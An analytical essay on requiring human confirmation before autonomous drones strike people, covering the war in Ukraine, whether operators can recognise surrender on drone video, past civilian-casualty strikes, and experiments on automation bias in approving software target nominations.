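Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* judges such software well able to identify armoured vehicles and howitzers, but expects it to struggle with the civilian cars that troops on both sides use. Identifying people is harder still. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS analyst, told the Kyiv Independent that nobody had solved the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, "or even a soldier and a civilian". One reason is that most of Ukraine's huge store of video comes from cheap analogue cameras.

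The best-documented strike by a self-targeting drone was aimed at an object. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer, no antennas, and unencrypted code showing what the drone had been trained to recognise. People had sent it to that station, and its software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

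The strike was therefore anti-materiel. A confirmation rule limited to strikes on people would not have covered it, but the existing ban on attacking civilian objects did.

### Seconds of delay

Ukraine has kept a human decision even in air defence, where an operator has far less time than against soldiers on foot. In June 2026 its defence ministry announced that an interceptor drone had shot down a Russian Shahed long-range attack drone with 95 percent of the process automated. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that an operator still had to click once. If that click is acceptable against an aircraft that may hit a city, it is hard to see why it would be unacceptable against a person on foot.

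Confirmation need not take much time either. The software can track a person while it waits, and the drone can fly closer so that it is in position to dive when the operator answers. Delay is a more serious problem for guns, and not only in Velez-Green's sniper example. A dozen attackers may cross the last fifty metres before an operator has approved them one at a time. The operator can confirm the dozen as a group, provided that the approval covers only those people and not anyone who arrives later. Group approval does not solve the problem in the sniper example, and a soldier who appears in a doorway for two seconds will also sometimes escape because someone had to approve the shot.

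These losses are real, but they are small compared with the gain from terminal guidance. They also occur with every weapon a person aims, including a rifle.

### Scarce operators

Flying takes up most of a drone pilot's time. Under heavy jamming, a crew might fly eight or nine drones for one hit, and each flight takes skill. With terminal guidance, the crew needs fewer flights and less skill, and CSIS found that soldiers can learn the autonomous modes in half an hour to a day. Swarms can save more labour. In the small Ukrainian groups described in *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*, the drones coordinate when each one strikes, based on distance, battery power and remaining munitions. An operator could select the person or squad and leave that coordination to the software.

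So the shortage of operators is a strong argument against having one pilot fly each drone, and a weaker one against requiring human approval, though the case against approval strengthens as the number of drones grows. If an army had thousands of drones searching for people at once, approvals would queue, and there is a separate question of how many an operator can properly consider. The Pentagon is planning for large numbers. Its proposed Autonomous Warfare Command is to build "scalable, cost-effective" unmanned forces and be ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to the memo that Vincent obtained. Azhnyuk, who has every reason to be optimistic, told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in single demonstrations but that "massive deployment" was nowhere in sight.

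Mandatory confirmation can also endanger operators, because without the approval step some crews could launch and leave. Fedorov's main argument for robots is that they keep soldiers alive, and a crew commander told the Pulitzer Center that getting a pilot to a position had become "a whole special operation". But an operator who only approves strikes can work further back if the link reaches that far, and some crews already use a fixed-wing drone as a relay for the FPV it carries.

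### An opponent without the rule

Fedorov's comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Nuclear weapons deter because a few of them can destroy a country, and a drone that targets individual riflemen cannot do that. The remaining worry is the ordinary one that the other side will kill more soldiers for less money.

The size of that advantage depends on how much an army would gain by skipping approval when it already has terminal guidance, fibre-optic cable and automatic navigation. On present evidence, the gain is small. Fedorov himself estimates that drones inflict about 95 percent of Russian casualties at the front, and Ukraine reached that figure while people chose nearly all the human targets. Russia's cheap, widely used Molniya drone also normally has an operator who locks the target before the link fails. According to CSIS, about 2,200 launches of the newer Molniya were reported in September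 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancet.

The war is a rough test of a rule that binds only one side. Ukraine's rules prohibited fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, at least as of June 2026, while Russia had been flying V2Us without a modem since the previous autumn. In July, Kramer described the war as having tilted in Ukraine's favour. This is weak evidence against the idea that the side with the rule soon loses, because many other things affected the war and the V2U may be too rare to matter.

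This advantage could grow, since jammers may reach further and the software will improve. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview with the Fourth Law's communications director, takes its title from the claim that nobody can stop the development any more. The company sells the modules and so has an interest in this claim, but the claim may be correct. McAuliffe (2026), who has no such commercial interest, worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will lead autonomous systems to replace targeting by humans completely.

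Suspicion drives the race toward autonomous weapons as much as performance does. An army that finds a wrecked drone without a modem cannot easily tell whether a person chose the target before launch or the software chose it afterward. If each side assumes the other lets software choose, both have a reason to drop human confirmation, even if neither gains much by it.

### What it costs to kill the wrong people

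Critics of the rule usually count the enemy soldiers who escape but not the mistakes that human approval might prevent. Kramer describes the front as overlapping zones, wider than the 18-mile range of standard artillery shells, in which either army can kill anyone who moves. Infantry from both sides walk through these zones, often in similar mud-covered clothes. If the software cannot tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, a commander who releases drones to hunt people has to keep friendly troops out of the area. Like a minefield, the drones then deny the ground to both armies.

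The captain who brings new technology into Ukraine's Khartia brigade, where Lipa serves, does not oppose AI. But the captain and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

Wrongful killing also has military disadvantages. Enemy soldiers who expect a drone to kill them whatever they do have no reason to stop fighting. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. An army that wants prisoners to exchange or question needs enemy soldiers to believe that they can surrender.

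Human confirmation doesn't help if the operator would approve the same mistaken strikes the weapon would have made on its own, so commanders have their own reason to want a good operator with a clear picture of the situation.

### An exception for wartime

Governments that accept mandatory confirmation in principle may ask to suspend it in war. Armies use these weapons almost only in war, so the rule would rarely apply if it had a general wartime exception. Any exception has to be narrower, and the obvious versions differ considerably.

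One proposed exception would let a drone select human targets by itself whenever it loses its link. Jamming is now routine at the front, so the exception would apply in most of the places where the confirmation rule matters. It would also let the enemy suspend the rule by jamming the link, or a crew suspend it by switching off its own transmitter.

A second version would limit the exception by place and time. A senior commander could allow attacks without human confirmation in a marked strip for a few hours, after checking that no civilians or friendly troops were in it, and would be personally accountable for that decision. This is close to what American officials could already approve under the senior review. It would be useful against an assault across open ground under heavy jamming, and it is the most defensible exception on military grounds. However, the software would not protect wounded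 soldiers lying in the strip.

The third exception would let a state drop the rule once its enemy had done so. As a precedent, many states, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to reply in kind under the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas. The main armies in Europe did not use gas in battle during the Second World War, partly because they feared retaliation. Japan used it in China, which could not retaliate. But violations of a confirmation rule would be harder to prove, because gas leaves evidence in its victims while a drone strike looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the target. A government under pressure could invoke the exception on evidence no better than the reports of the V2U attack in May 2025.

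Ukraine's experience suggests that a rule can last under extreme pressure but will sometimes be broken. While fighting for its existence, Ukraine kept a formal ban on autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Yet its forces reportedly tested drones that hunted soldiers in 2024, when it is unclear whether the ban was in place, and Fedorov says Ukraine later tried self-targeting weapons in Crimea. In 2025, five states that were not at war gave notice to leave the landmine treaty.

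Armies are most likely to follow a confirmation rule that is easy to obey, which is a reason to limit it to strikes on people and to let them lock a target early and have the weapon continue without a communications link. If the rule required constant control, crews would start ignoring it at the first serious jamming, and might then ignore the approval requirement too. Any exception should also expire automatically, unlike the American waiver for urgent military need. A thirty-day limit would at least force someone to request the exception again.

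## Whether operators can recognise surrender or injury through a drone's sensors

An operator who must approve a strike can spare a soldier who has surrendered or collapsed from wounds, but only if they notice. The operator may be several kilometres away or on another continent, and usually has only video to go on. The video shows much less than someone standing in the same field would see, and how much less depends on the camera, the distance and the kind of drone.

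### How many pixels a person covers

In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army scientist, published thresholds that engineers still use to rate cameras. He tested how many pairs of dark and light lines a viewer had to resolve across a target's narrowest dimension. One pair gave an even chance of detecting the target. Viewers needed about four pairs to recognise its type, for example a person rather than a truck, and about 6.4 to identify it more closely. A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each pair, so the thresholds come to 2, 8 and roughly 13 pixels.

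Suppose the loitering munition over the farmland has a camera with a picture 1,280 pixels wide and a 10-degree field of view. At 1,000 metres the picture spans 2 × 1,000 × tan 5°, or about 175 metres, so each metre gets 7.3 pixels. The person on the track is about half a metre wide and 1.8 metres tall, and covers roughly 4 by 13 pixels when the camera looks from the side, which is enough to detect someone. By Johnson's figures, the operator would have an even chance of recognising a person at about 460 metres, and of identifying what sort of person it is at about 290.

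Neither threshold covers whether a viewer can tell what the person is doing. An arm is about 10 centimetres thick, so it covers less than one pixel at 1,000 metres and reaches two only at about 370 metres. These figures are rough. Johnson's viewers looked at stationary targets, and a waving arm is easier to notice than a still one. On the other hand, the thresholds give a viewer only an even chance of being right, which is a poor standard for deciding whether to kill someone.

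A zoom lens that narrows the view to one degree makes the same person about 37 pixels wide at 1,000 metres, and the operator can probably see both arms. But the picture then spans only 17 metres, so the operator could miss the rest of the squad still firing from the next ditch, or a child about to come through a gate.

FPV drones have the opposite problem. Their pilots need a wide view to fly, often around 120 degrees, and a cheap analogue camera may resolve about 700 points across it. At 20 metres, a person's body would be five to nine pixels wide, depending on the lens. At 70 kilometres an hour, the drone covers that distance in about a second. A pilot who circles first sees more, but circling uses battery power and gives the target time to hide or shoot.

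This complicates early approval, the best answer to jamming. At 2,000 metres, where NORDA Dynamics' guidance module can now lock on, the munition in the example would show a person less than two pixels wide. Operators can sensibly approve a strike on a tank or a building at that range, but they would need a much better lens to check whether someone on foot has both hands up.

### Heat, angle and a weak signal

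Thermal cameras show differences in temperature, so a person stands out at night or against cold ground. They do not show colour, so the operator cannot tell a uniform from a farmer's jacket or a white cloth from a green one. The thermal cameras on small drones also tend to have fewer pixels than the daylight cameras.

The viewing angle also affects what an operator can recognise. From directly overhead, a body lying on the ground is easiest to see, but raised arms look short and overlap the head and shoulders. A slanted view shows raised arms better, but a wall or hedge can hide people behind it.

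The radio link further limits what the operator can see. To save bandwidth, video software sends mainly what has changed since the last frame and simplifies fine texture, so a small, slow-moving object can blur into the background. A satellite link typically delays the picture by a second or two. Small drones often lose their signal as they descend behind trees or buildings, which is when the operator would otherwise get the closest look.

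### Which signs survive bad video

| Sign | On poor video | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Raised hands | Visible from the side at a few hundred metres, hard to see from above | Waving to comrades, shielding the face, throwing something |
| Dropped weapon | Easy to miss, and a rifle on the ground is usually too thin to see | Freeing both hands to dig, climb or carry a casualty |
| White cloth | Clear in colour if someone waves it, faint or invisible on thermal | A bandage, a shirt, or a wish to negotiate |
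| Lying still | Easy to see, especially on thermal | Taking cover, sleeping, playing dead, or death |
| Crawling | Visible as slow movement, though the limbs may blur | Advancing under fire, or heading for cover |

Signs of injury are easier to see than signs of surrender, but harder to interpret. A soldier who hears a drone may well lie still in the hope that it will pass, and looks much the same as one who is unconscious. An unwounded soldier who plays dead to avoid attack has broken no rule, but has not surrendered and remains a lawful target. The video may therefore not show whether an operator who drops a second grenade to make sure is attacking a lawful target or killing a helpless person.

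Crawling is especially hard for a drone operator to interpret. A wounded soldier loses his legal protection if he tries to escape, and one who drags himself towards a trench could be looking for a medic or for a rifle.

Signs of surrender that involve large objects are easier to recognise. According to Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), tank crews usually surrender by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the tank. Several people standing on a tank are hard to mistake for anything else. Sparrow thinks machines might learn to recognise such signs, and a submarine surfacing under a white flag, well before they can recognise infantry surrendering in a town or a jungle.

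### What Sparrow's argument implies for human viewers

Sparrow, writing about machines, mainly argues that surrender is an intention that someone else has to recognise. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control, and to make this so plain to the enemy that ignoring it would be unreasonable. An observer also has to judge whether the surrender is genuine, because some soldiers fake surrender so they can shoot at whoever comes forward.

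Sparrow argues that people are good at recognising surrender because evolution has equipped them to read each other's minds. But they do this using faces, voices and small movements, and in person they can also shout a question and wait for the answer. A drone operator has the same ability as a soldier in the field but far less information to use. So even if machines will struggle to recognise surrender, it does not follow that an operator behind a screen will do well.

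A remote operator can be more patient than infantry in judging whether a surrender is real, because waiting risks a drone rather than a life. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and three British soldiers who went to accept the surrender died under fire. Other Argentines may have fired without having seen the flag. Whoever collects the prisoners still faces that danger.

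Sparrow also sets out three possible standards for how well a machine should recognise surrender: as well as soldiers actually do, as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. The first is the lowest, because soldiers are sometimes careless about surrender. Sparrow points out that we already expect reasonable effort of human soldiers, and that seems the right standard for an operator too. With a drone, reasonable effort could include flying closer, switching from thermal to colour, or watching for another ten seconds. An operator who could have taken these steps but approved the strike without them has not met that standard.

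Sparrow doubts that requiring human permission would solve the problem. The requirement helps only if it applies to every attack, since a weapon that requests permission only in doubtful cases will attack without it when the system has wrongly ruled out surrender. Requiring human confirmation before every attack on a person meets that condition. Sparrow also objects that the requirement means forgoing attacks when communications fail or the fighting is too fast. That is the military argument against the rule and does not concern what operators can see.

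### Soldiers who have surrendered to drones

In 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at a Pioneer, an unarmed American drone that the battleship *Wisconsin* used to direct its guns. The soldiers had learned that shelling followed when the drone appeared. The operators recognised the surrender, helped by the large, bright cloths and the drone's slow flight, which gave them time to look.

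In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier alone in a trench and under attack from Ukrainian drones gestured to one of them that he wanted to live. Its operators held fire and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines while his own side shelled him. His gestures were ambiguous on camera, and the note gave the operators a way to check what he meant.

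Ukraine had already tried to remove the ambiguity in advance. Its "I Want to Live" programme tells Russian soldiers how to surrender, and its procedure for drones, as Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) describes it, works as follows:

1. The soldier contacts a hotline and receives a meeting place.
2. When a quadcopter arrives, the soldier stays in view of it and raises both hands.
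3. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge the surrender.
4. The drone flies off in an obvious direction, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops.

The defence ministry counted 1.2 million inquiries to the programme in its first months, but by February 2023 it had publicly confirmed only one surrender to a drone. The number has grown since. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, traces the pattern of surrenders to drones back to at least mid-2023 and reports on an operation near Kharkiv in which Russian troops surrendered to unmanned systems without any Ukrainian soldier entering the area. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, General Mingus and Lieutenant Colonel Harris describe the operation as a glimpse of future warfare.

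These cases show that recognition is possible, but they give little indication of how often it fails. Captors willingly publish videos of successful surrenders, whereas an operator who misses a surrender and kills the soldier may never know. Nobody seems to have published a failure rate.

The successful surrenders to drones happened under similar conditions. The drones could hover, the operators wanted prisoners and could respond in some way, and in Ukraine troops were near enough to receive the prisoner. Almost none of these conditions hold for a one-way munition with a few minutes of battery left, and most of the argument about confirmation concerns weapons of that kind.

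### Uruzgan and Kabul

The best-documented failures involve large American drones with much better cameras than an FPV's. On 21 February 2010, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, American helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians, killing up to 23 and injuring 12. A Predator had been watching the vehicles for hours. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the commander on the ground believed the vehicles held insurgents who were trying to outflank his unit. The Predator's crew gave inaccurate reports, and ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force.

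Some of that information came from other people watching the same video. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes a team with two "screeners" who studied the Predator's images at Hurlburt, an air force base in Florida. In the geographer Derek Gregory's account of the night, reconstructed from the investigation file and published by Geographical Imaginations, the screeners reported children and the crew passed this on as "possible children". The qualification might have been fair, given the picture, but the commander could not see what the screeners saw and had to rely on the crew's wording.

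Holder (2022) argues in *Compliance Trap* that legal checks made this worse. The crews knew which facts would make an attack lawful, so they looked for men of military age and manoeuvres that suggested hostile intent, and they dismissed signs of women and children. Holder thinks their skill at building a legal case kept them from asking what else might be happening. If Holder is right, adding another legal question to the operator's screen could lead the operator to look for evidence that supports the strike.

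The helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Hours of drone video had not prevented the attack, and the crew saw the clothing from nearby only after the first missiles had struck.

In Kabul on 29 August 2021, American forces followed a white Toyota for eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile, killing three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication failures, and finds no violation of law. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that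 officials had intelligence that a Corolla would be used to attack the airport, but never tracked that car. Once they suspected Ahmadi, they thought the water cans he was loading were explosives.

Before a US drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Afghanistan, nobody noticed a child who was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the investigation, watched the footage afterwards and said that the child was "100 percent not obvious" even to an image analyst, as quoted in The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* describes two video feeds, one blurry and one clearer and mostly in colour. The blurry one shows people moving in the courtyard several minutes before the strike. Other civilians may not have been in the picture. The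 Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* quotes a witness statement that describes them as "masked in the courtyard".

The New York Times found a similar mistake in the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. In Ramadi in 2015, American forces struck a building after observers saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object", which was actually a child, into a fighting position there.

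None of these people was trying to surrender, so the cases do not show how well operators recognise surrender. They do weaken the assumption that more time and more viewers will make up for poor images. In both Uruzgan and Kabul, the observers had hours, and their first interpretation shaped how they understood what they saw afterwards. No software label misled them, although a label could add its own bias. Said's investigation recommended adding someone to the strike team to argue against the prevailing interpretation, which might help more than better cameras.

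Defenders of autonomous weapons can use this record to support their case. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) addresses the objection that machines cannot recognise subtle cues of surrender, and presents modern autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal war. Software does not get bored or attached to a theory after eight hours, and it might have flagged the child in Kabul. But it works from the same images as the operator, so if the images do not show a soldier's hands, neither can tell where the hands are.

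The main problem in Kherson, a Ukrainian city that Russian drone pilots have attacked since Ukraine recaptured it, was deliberate attacks on civilians rather than poor video. Reports indicate a systematic effort to terrorise civilians with FPV drones, according to Articles of War's *Terrorizing Civilians and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that drone attacks along Kherson's bank of the Dnipro had killed almost 150 civilians in under a year and amounted to war crimes and to murder as a crime against humanity. The live video counted as evidence of intent, because the pilots could see whom they were attacking. A person selected each victim, so a confirmation rule would not have prevented these deaths.

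### Whether a soldier can surrender to an aircraft

On 22 February 2007 an American Apache helicopter attacked a group of insurgents near Baghdad after a mortar attack. Two of them drove off in a dump truck, and when the crew fired on it the men got out and tried to surrender. The crew recognised this and reported it. *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2011) quotes a military log of the reply, which was that a lawyer "states they can not surrender to aircraft" and that the men were still valid targets. The crew fired a Hellfire missile and missed. The men ran into a shack, and the crew asked again, received approval and killed both.

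The crew saw the surrender and people approved the attack at each stage, but the legal advice failed. Claude Bruderlein, a specialist in humanitarian policy at Harvard, called the advice "ridiculous" and said that protection does not depend on the attacker's capacity to capture anyone. He thought the crew and the officer who cleared them would be guilty of war crimes if the log was accurate, though the lawyer would not. An expert quoted in Channel 4 News' *Iraq's secret war logs* also thought the men were protected if the pilot believed they were surrendering. Common Dreams (2010) found the evidence in the log too limited to say whether the lawyer was right, but noted that North Vietnamese soldiers had surrendered to American aircraft.

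Other helicopter crews in Iraq had accepted surrenders. Six weeks before the Apache killing, two men got out of a truck that helicopters had hit with rockets and surrendered to one of the crews, and ground troops came to detain them. When no troops were nearby, some crews stayed overhead until they arrived. The battalion involved in the Apache killing had held its fire in 1991 when Iraqi tank crews showed flags, according to the popular history site We Are The Mighty.

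Military lawyers still disagree about whether soldiers can surrender to an aircraft. On the strictest view they cannot, because the crew cannot take them into custody, so their surrender takes effect only when they reach ground troops. Bruderlein takes the opposite view. Most authorities fall between the two and ask whether accepting the surrender is feasible in the circumstances. Two officers who teach military law prefer this approach in an Articles of War piece on Ukraine's drone surrender programme. They conclude that a Russian soldier who comes to the meeting place, raises both hands and follows the drone has surrendered. They compare the operator to a single infantryman sent out to escort prisoners, and do not think the drone has to be armed, since soldiers can also surrender to a medic.

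Whether accepting a surrender is feasible depends partly on the weapon the attacker chooses, which weakens feasibility as a test. An army that sent only one-way munitions, which cannot hover and lead someone to safety as a quadcopter can, could argue that no surrender to them was ever feasible. But an operator does not need to be able to take prisoners to refrain from striking someone who is surrendering. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as quoted in Articles of War, an army may not refuse a surrender merely because guarding the prisoners would be inconvenient.

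A more serious difficulty arises when nobody can collect the soldiers who surrender. Sparrow notes that they might surrender to a drone, wait until it leaves and then rejoin the fight, which they would be entitled to do after a reasonable time. If that became common, operators would suspect every surrender. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into an attempt, a period of processing and completion. When a soldier surrenders to a drone, processing can last for hours, and the soldier has to remain visible and obey instructions throughout.

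When there is doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian, but it has no similar presumption that an enemy soldier is surrendering. Articles of War notes that the enemy need not presume a surrender that the soldier has not made clear. An operator who honestly cannot tell whether an enemy soldier's hands are up may often approve the strike lawfully. To protect that soldier, an army would have to go beyond what the law requires and order its operators to hold fire when the picture is unclear.

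Soldiers too badly wounded to defend themselves are protected even if they signal nothing and nobody can take them prisoner, so the Apache lawyer's argument would not apply to them even if it were sound. But an operator who sees a motionless shape four pixels wide has little basis for recognising a wound, so the strongest legal protection for the wounded may help them very little in practice.

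## Whether operators judge or merely approve

A clear image of a surrendering soldier does not protect him if the operator approves every strike the software proposes, which critics call rubber-stamping. Whether operators do this is hard to check, and experimental results conflict. Students and online volunteers mostly deferred to an AI adviser whose advice was random, while Israeli military personnel were warier of software than of human intelligence officers.

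### What makes an approval a rubber stamp

A nomination is a proposal by software that a particular person is a target. An army could measure how long an operator spends on each nomination, what share the operator refuses, and what share of the wrong ones the operator catches.

The time an operator takes to confirm an attack is easy to record but also easy to misread. An operator who has watched someone for ten minutes may need only three seconds to confirm, while another may look at a frozen picture for two minutes and learn nothing. A required minimum time can still rule out the worst cases, since nobody can check a face, a location and an intelligence file in two seconds.

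The refusal rate can also be misleading. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A careless operator refuses 50 at random and catches two or three of the wrong targets. A careful operator catches 40 of them and mistakenly refuses about 10 of the 950 correct ones. Both refuse about 5 percent, but the careless operator approves 47 or 48 wrong strikes and the careful one approves 10.

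Operators are rubber-stamping target nominations to the extent that they approve wrong ones as readily as right ones. Armies seldom know how much their operators do this, because they would need to know which nominations were wrong, and they may never find out after a strike.

Better software can make operators more likely to miss its errors. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched pictures resembling baggage X-rays for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. An operator who reviews 50 nominations a day, with software that errs once in 500, will see one error every two working weeks. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with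 one whose accuracy varied.

All three measures also leave out mistakes about people the software did not mark. An operator who looks only at the figure inside the box on the screen may miss a child outside it.

### How many operators it takes

The smallest number of operators who can keep up is a simple product:

operators ≥ nominations per minute × minutes per review

If software nominates 12 targets a minute and each review takes 20 seconds, four operators must work without a break to keep up. If each review takes two minutes, 24 operators are needed.

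Studies of air traffic controllers and of people supervising simulated missiles found that performance falls once they are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. If an estimate of the number of operators needed assumes they are always busy, dividing it by 0.7 gives a more realistic number.

| Time per review | Operators, if always busy | Operators, if busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 4 | 6 |
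| 2 minutes | 24 | 35 |
| 10 minutes | 120 | 172 |

A week has 168 hours, so an army needs at least four people to fill one seat around the clock and about 150 to fill 35 seats.

Nominations also arrive unevenly, so queues form well before operators reach full load. In the standard textbook model, where nominations arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average wait for a single operator is the average review time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With reviews averaging 20 seconds, the wait is 47 seconds at 70 percent, three minutes at 90 percent and more than six minutes at 95 percent. A group of operators sharing one queue would have shorter waits, but they would still climb steeply near full load. A person on foot may be out of sight in three minutes. Operators who see the queue growing can shorten it by spending less time on each nomination,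 so a sound procedure might turn into rubber-stamping without anyone ordering it.

Fatigue adds to the problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that tired participants in an undersea threat-detection task became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not make alert participants better at finding threats.

Twelve nominations a minute is a high rate to assume, however. It comes to more than 17,000 a day, which might suit a huge swarm but not any known campaign. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives a more modest illustration, in which human analysts identify a hundred lawful targets a year and an AI system produces fifty a day. Seven people working eight-hour shifts could spend a full hour on each of the fifty. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all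 fifty in about 17 minutes, so a shortage of staff would not explain such short reviews.

Shereshevsky worries that people might review all fifty targets carefully and approve them all. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many such targets alone, partly because they lacked the means to find and strike them. Software removes that limit. Shereshevsky presents this as theory rather than a finding, but it matters for the argument that confirmation gives the operator a chance to show mercy, because an operator with orders to get through fifty lawful targets has little room to do so.

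### Civilians advised by a machine

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants imagined directing an armed drone. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of innocent civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire.

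The robot disagreed at random half the time, regardless of whether the participant was right. When it disagreed, 135 students reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy dropped from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. In a second experiment, 423 online participants reversed theirs in 67.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy dropped from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Decisions about whether to fire changed about as often. A humanlike robot swayed people only slightly more than a plain machine that displayed text.

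Participants had little to go on except a fading memory, and nobody told them whether they had been right. Those in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Deferring to it made sense given that belief, but the belief was mistaken, and the robot had told them it could be wrong. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. It is closest to a situation in which an operator sees a blurred figure, cannot check anything, and hears that the software has high confidence.

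More reassuringly, participants who first thought they had seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who thought they had seen enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a larger sample and a task that people could partly check. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, with part of the aircraft hidden. Once they had answered, an AI system or a human analyst usually offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

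Participants switched their answers 23 percent of the time. Since random advice contradicts a person about half the time, they gave way in somewhat under half of the disagreements, less often than in the drone experiments. Among those with an AI adviser, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. The pattern is real but small. Because switching is not always a mistake, the study is better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of who follows it wrongly.

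An older experiment is a closer test of what confirmation is meant to do, because its participants had information the computer lacked. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students a paper chart of Tomahawk missiles in flight and asked which one to divert to a newly discovered target. Each student did the task once with a computer's ranked suggestions and once without. For half of the students, the computer's top suggestion was wrong because of an intelligence report that the algorithm could not take into account.

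The suggestions made students faster but not more accurate overall, and students made significantly more errors when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Cummings and Guerlain then left recommendations out of their next prototype. The students were choosing a missile, not deciding whether to kill someone, and they were not under fire. But the operator of an armed drone may also be given a wrong suggestion, for example to fire on a man with a rifle when a patrol has just reported by radio that he is a friendly guard.

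Cummings and Guerlain used a ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. They feared automation bias at both levels, because an operator who is involved only at the end has skipped the steps that would reveal a bad choice. A confirmation rule protects people better than a veto when the operator does nothing, but it may not protect them much better when the operator trusts the computer too readily.

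Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Unlike the people in the drone experiments, the radiologists had the whole image in front of them for as long as they looked. They also did not have to decide under fire, which is unlikely to improve accuracy.

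### Soldiers and cadets

Two studies with military participants are more encouraging. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the nine-country study. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent.

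Both figures appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. In a model restricted to wrong advice, the rates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The apparent risk doubles, but the cadets' rate is still less than half the civilians'. The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested and were nearly twice as likely to switch for a well-tested one.

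Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concluded that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That comparison is shaky because the measure counts everyone who did not switch after correct advice, which probably includes people whose first answer was already right. They acknowledged that the measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

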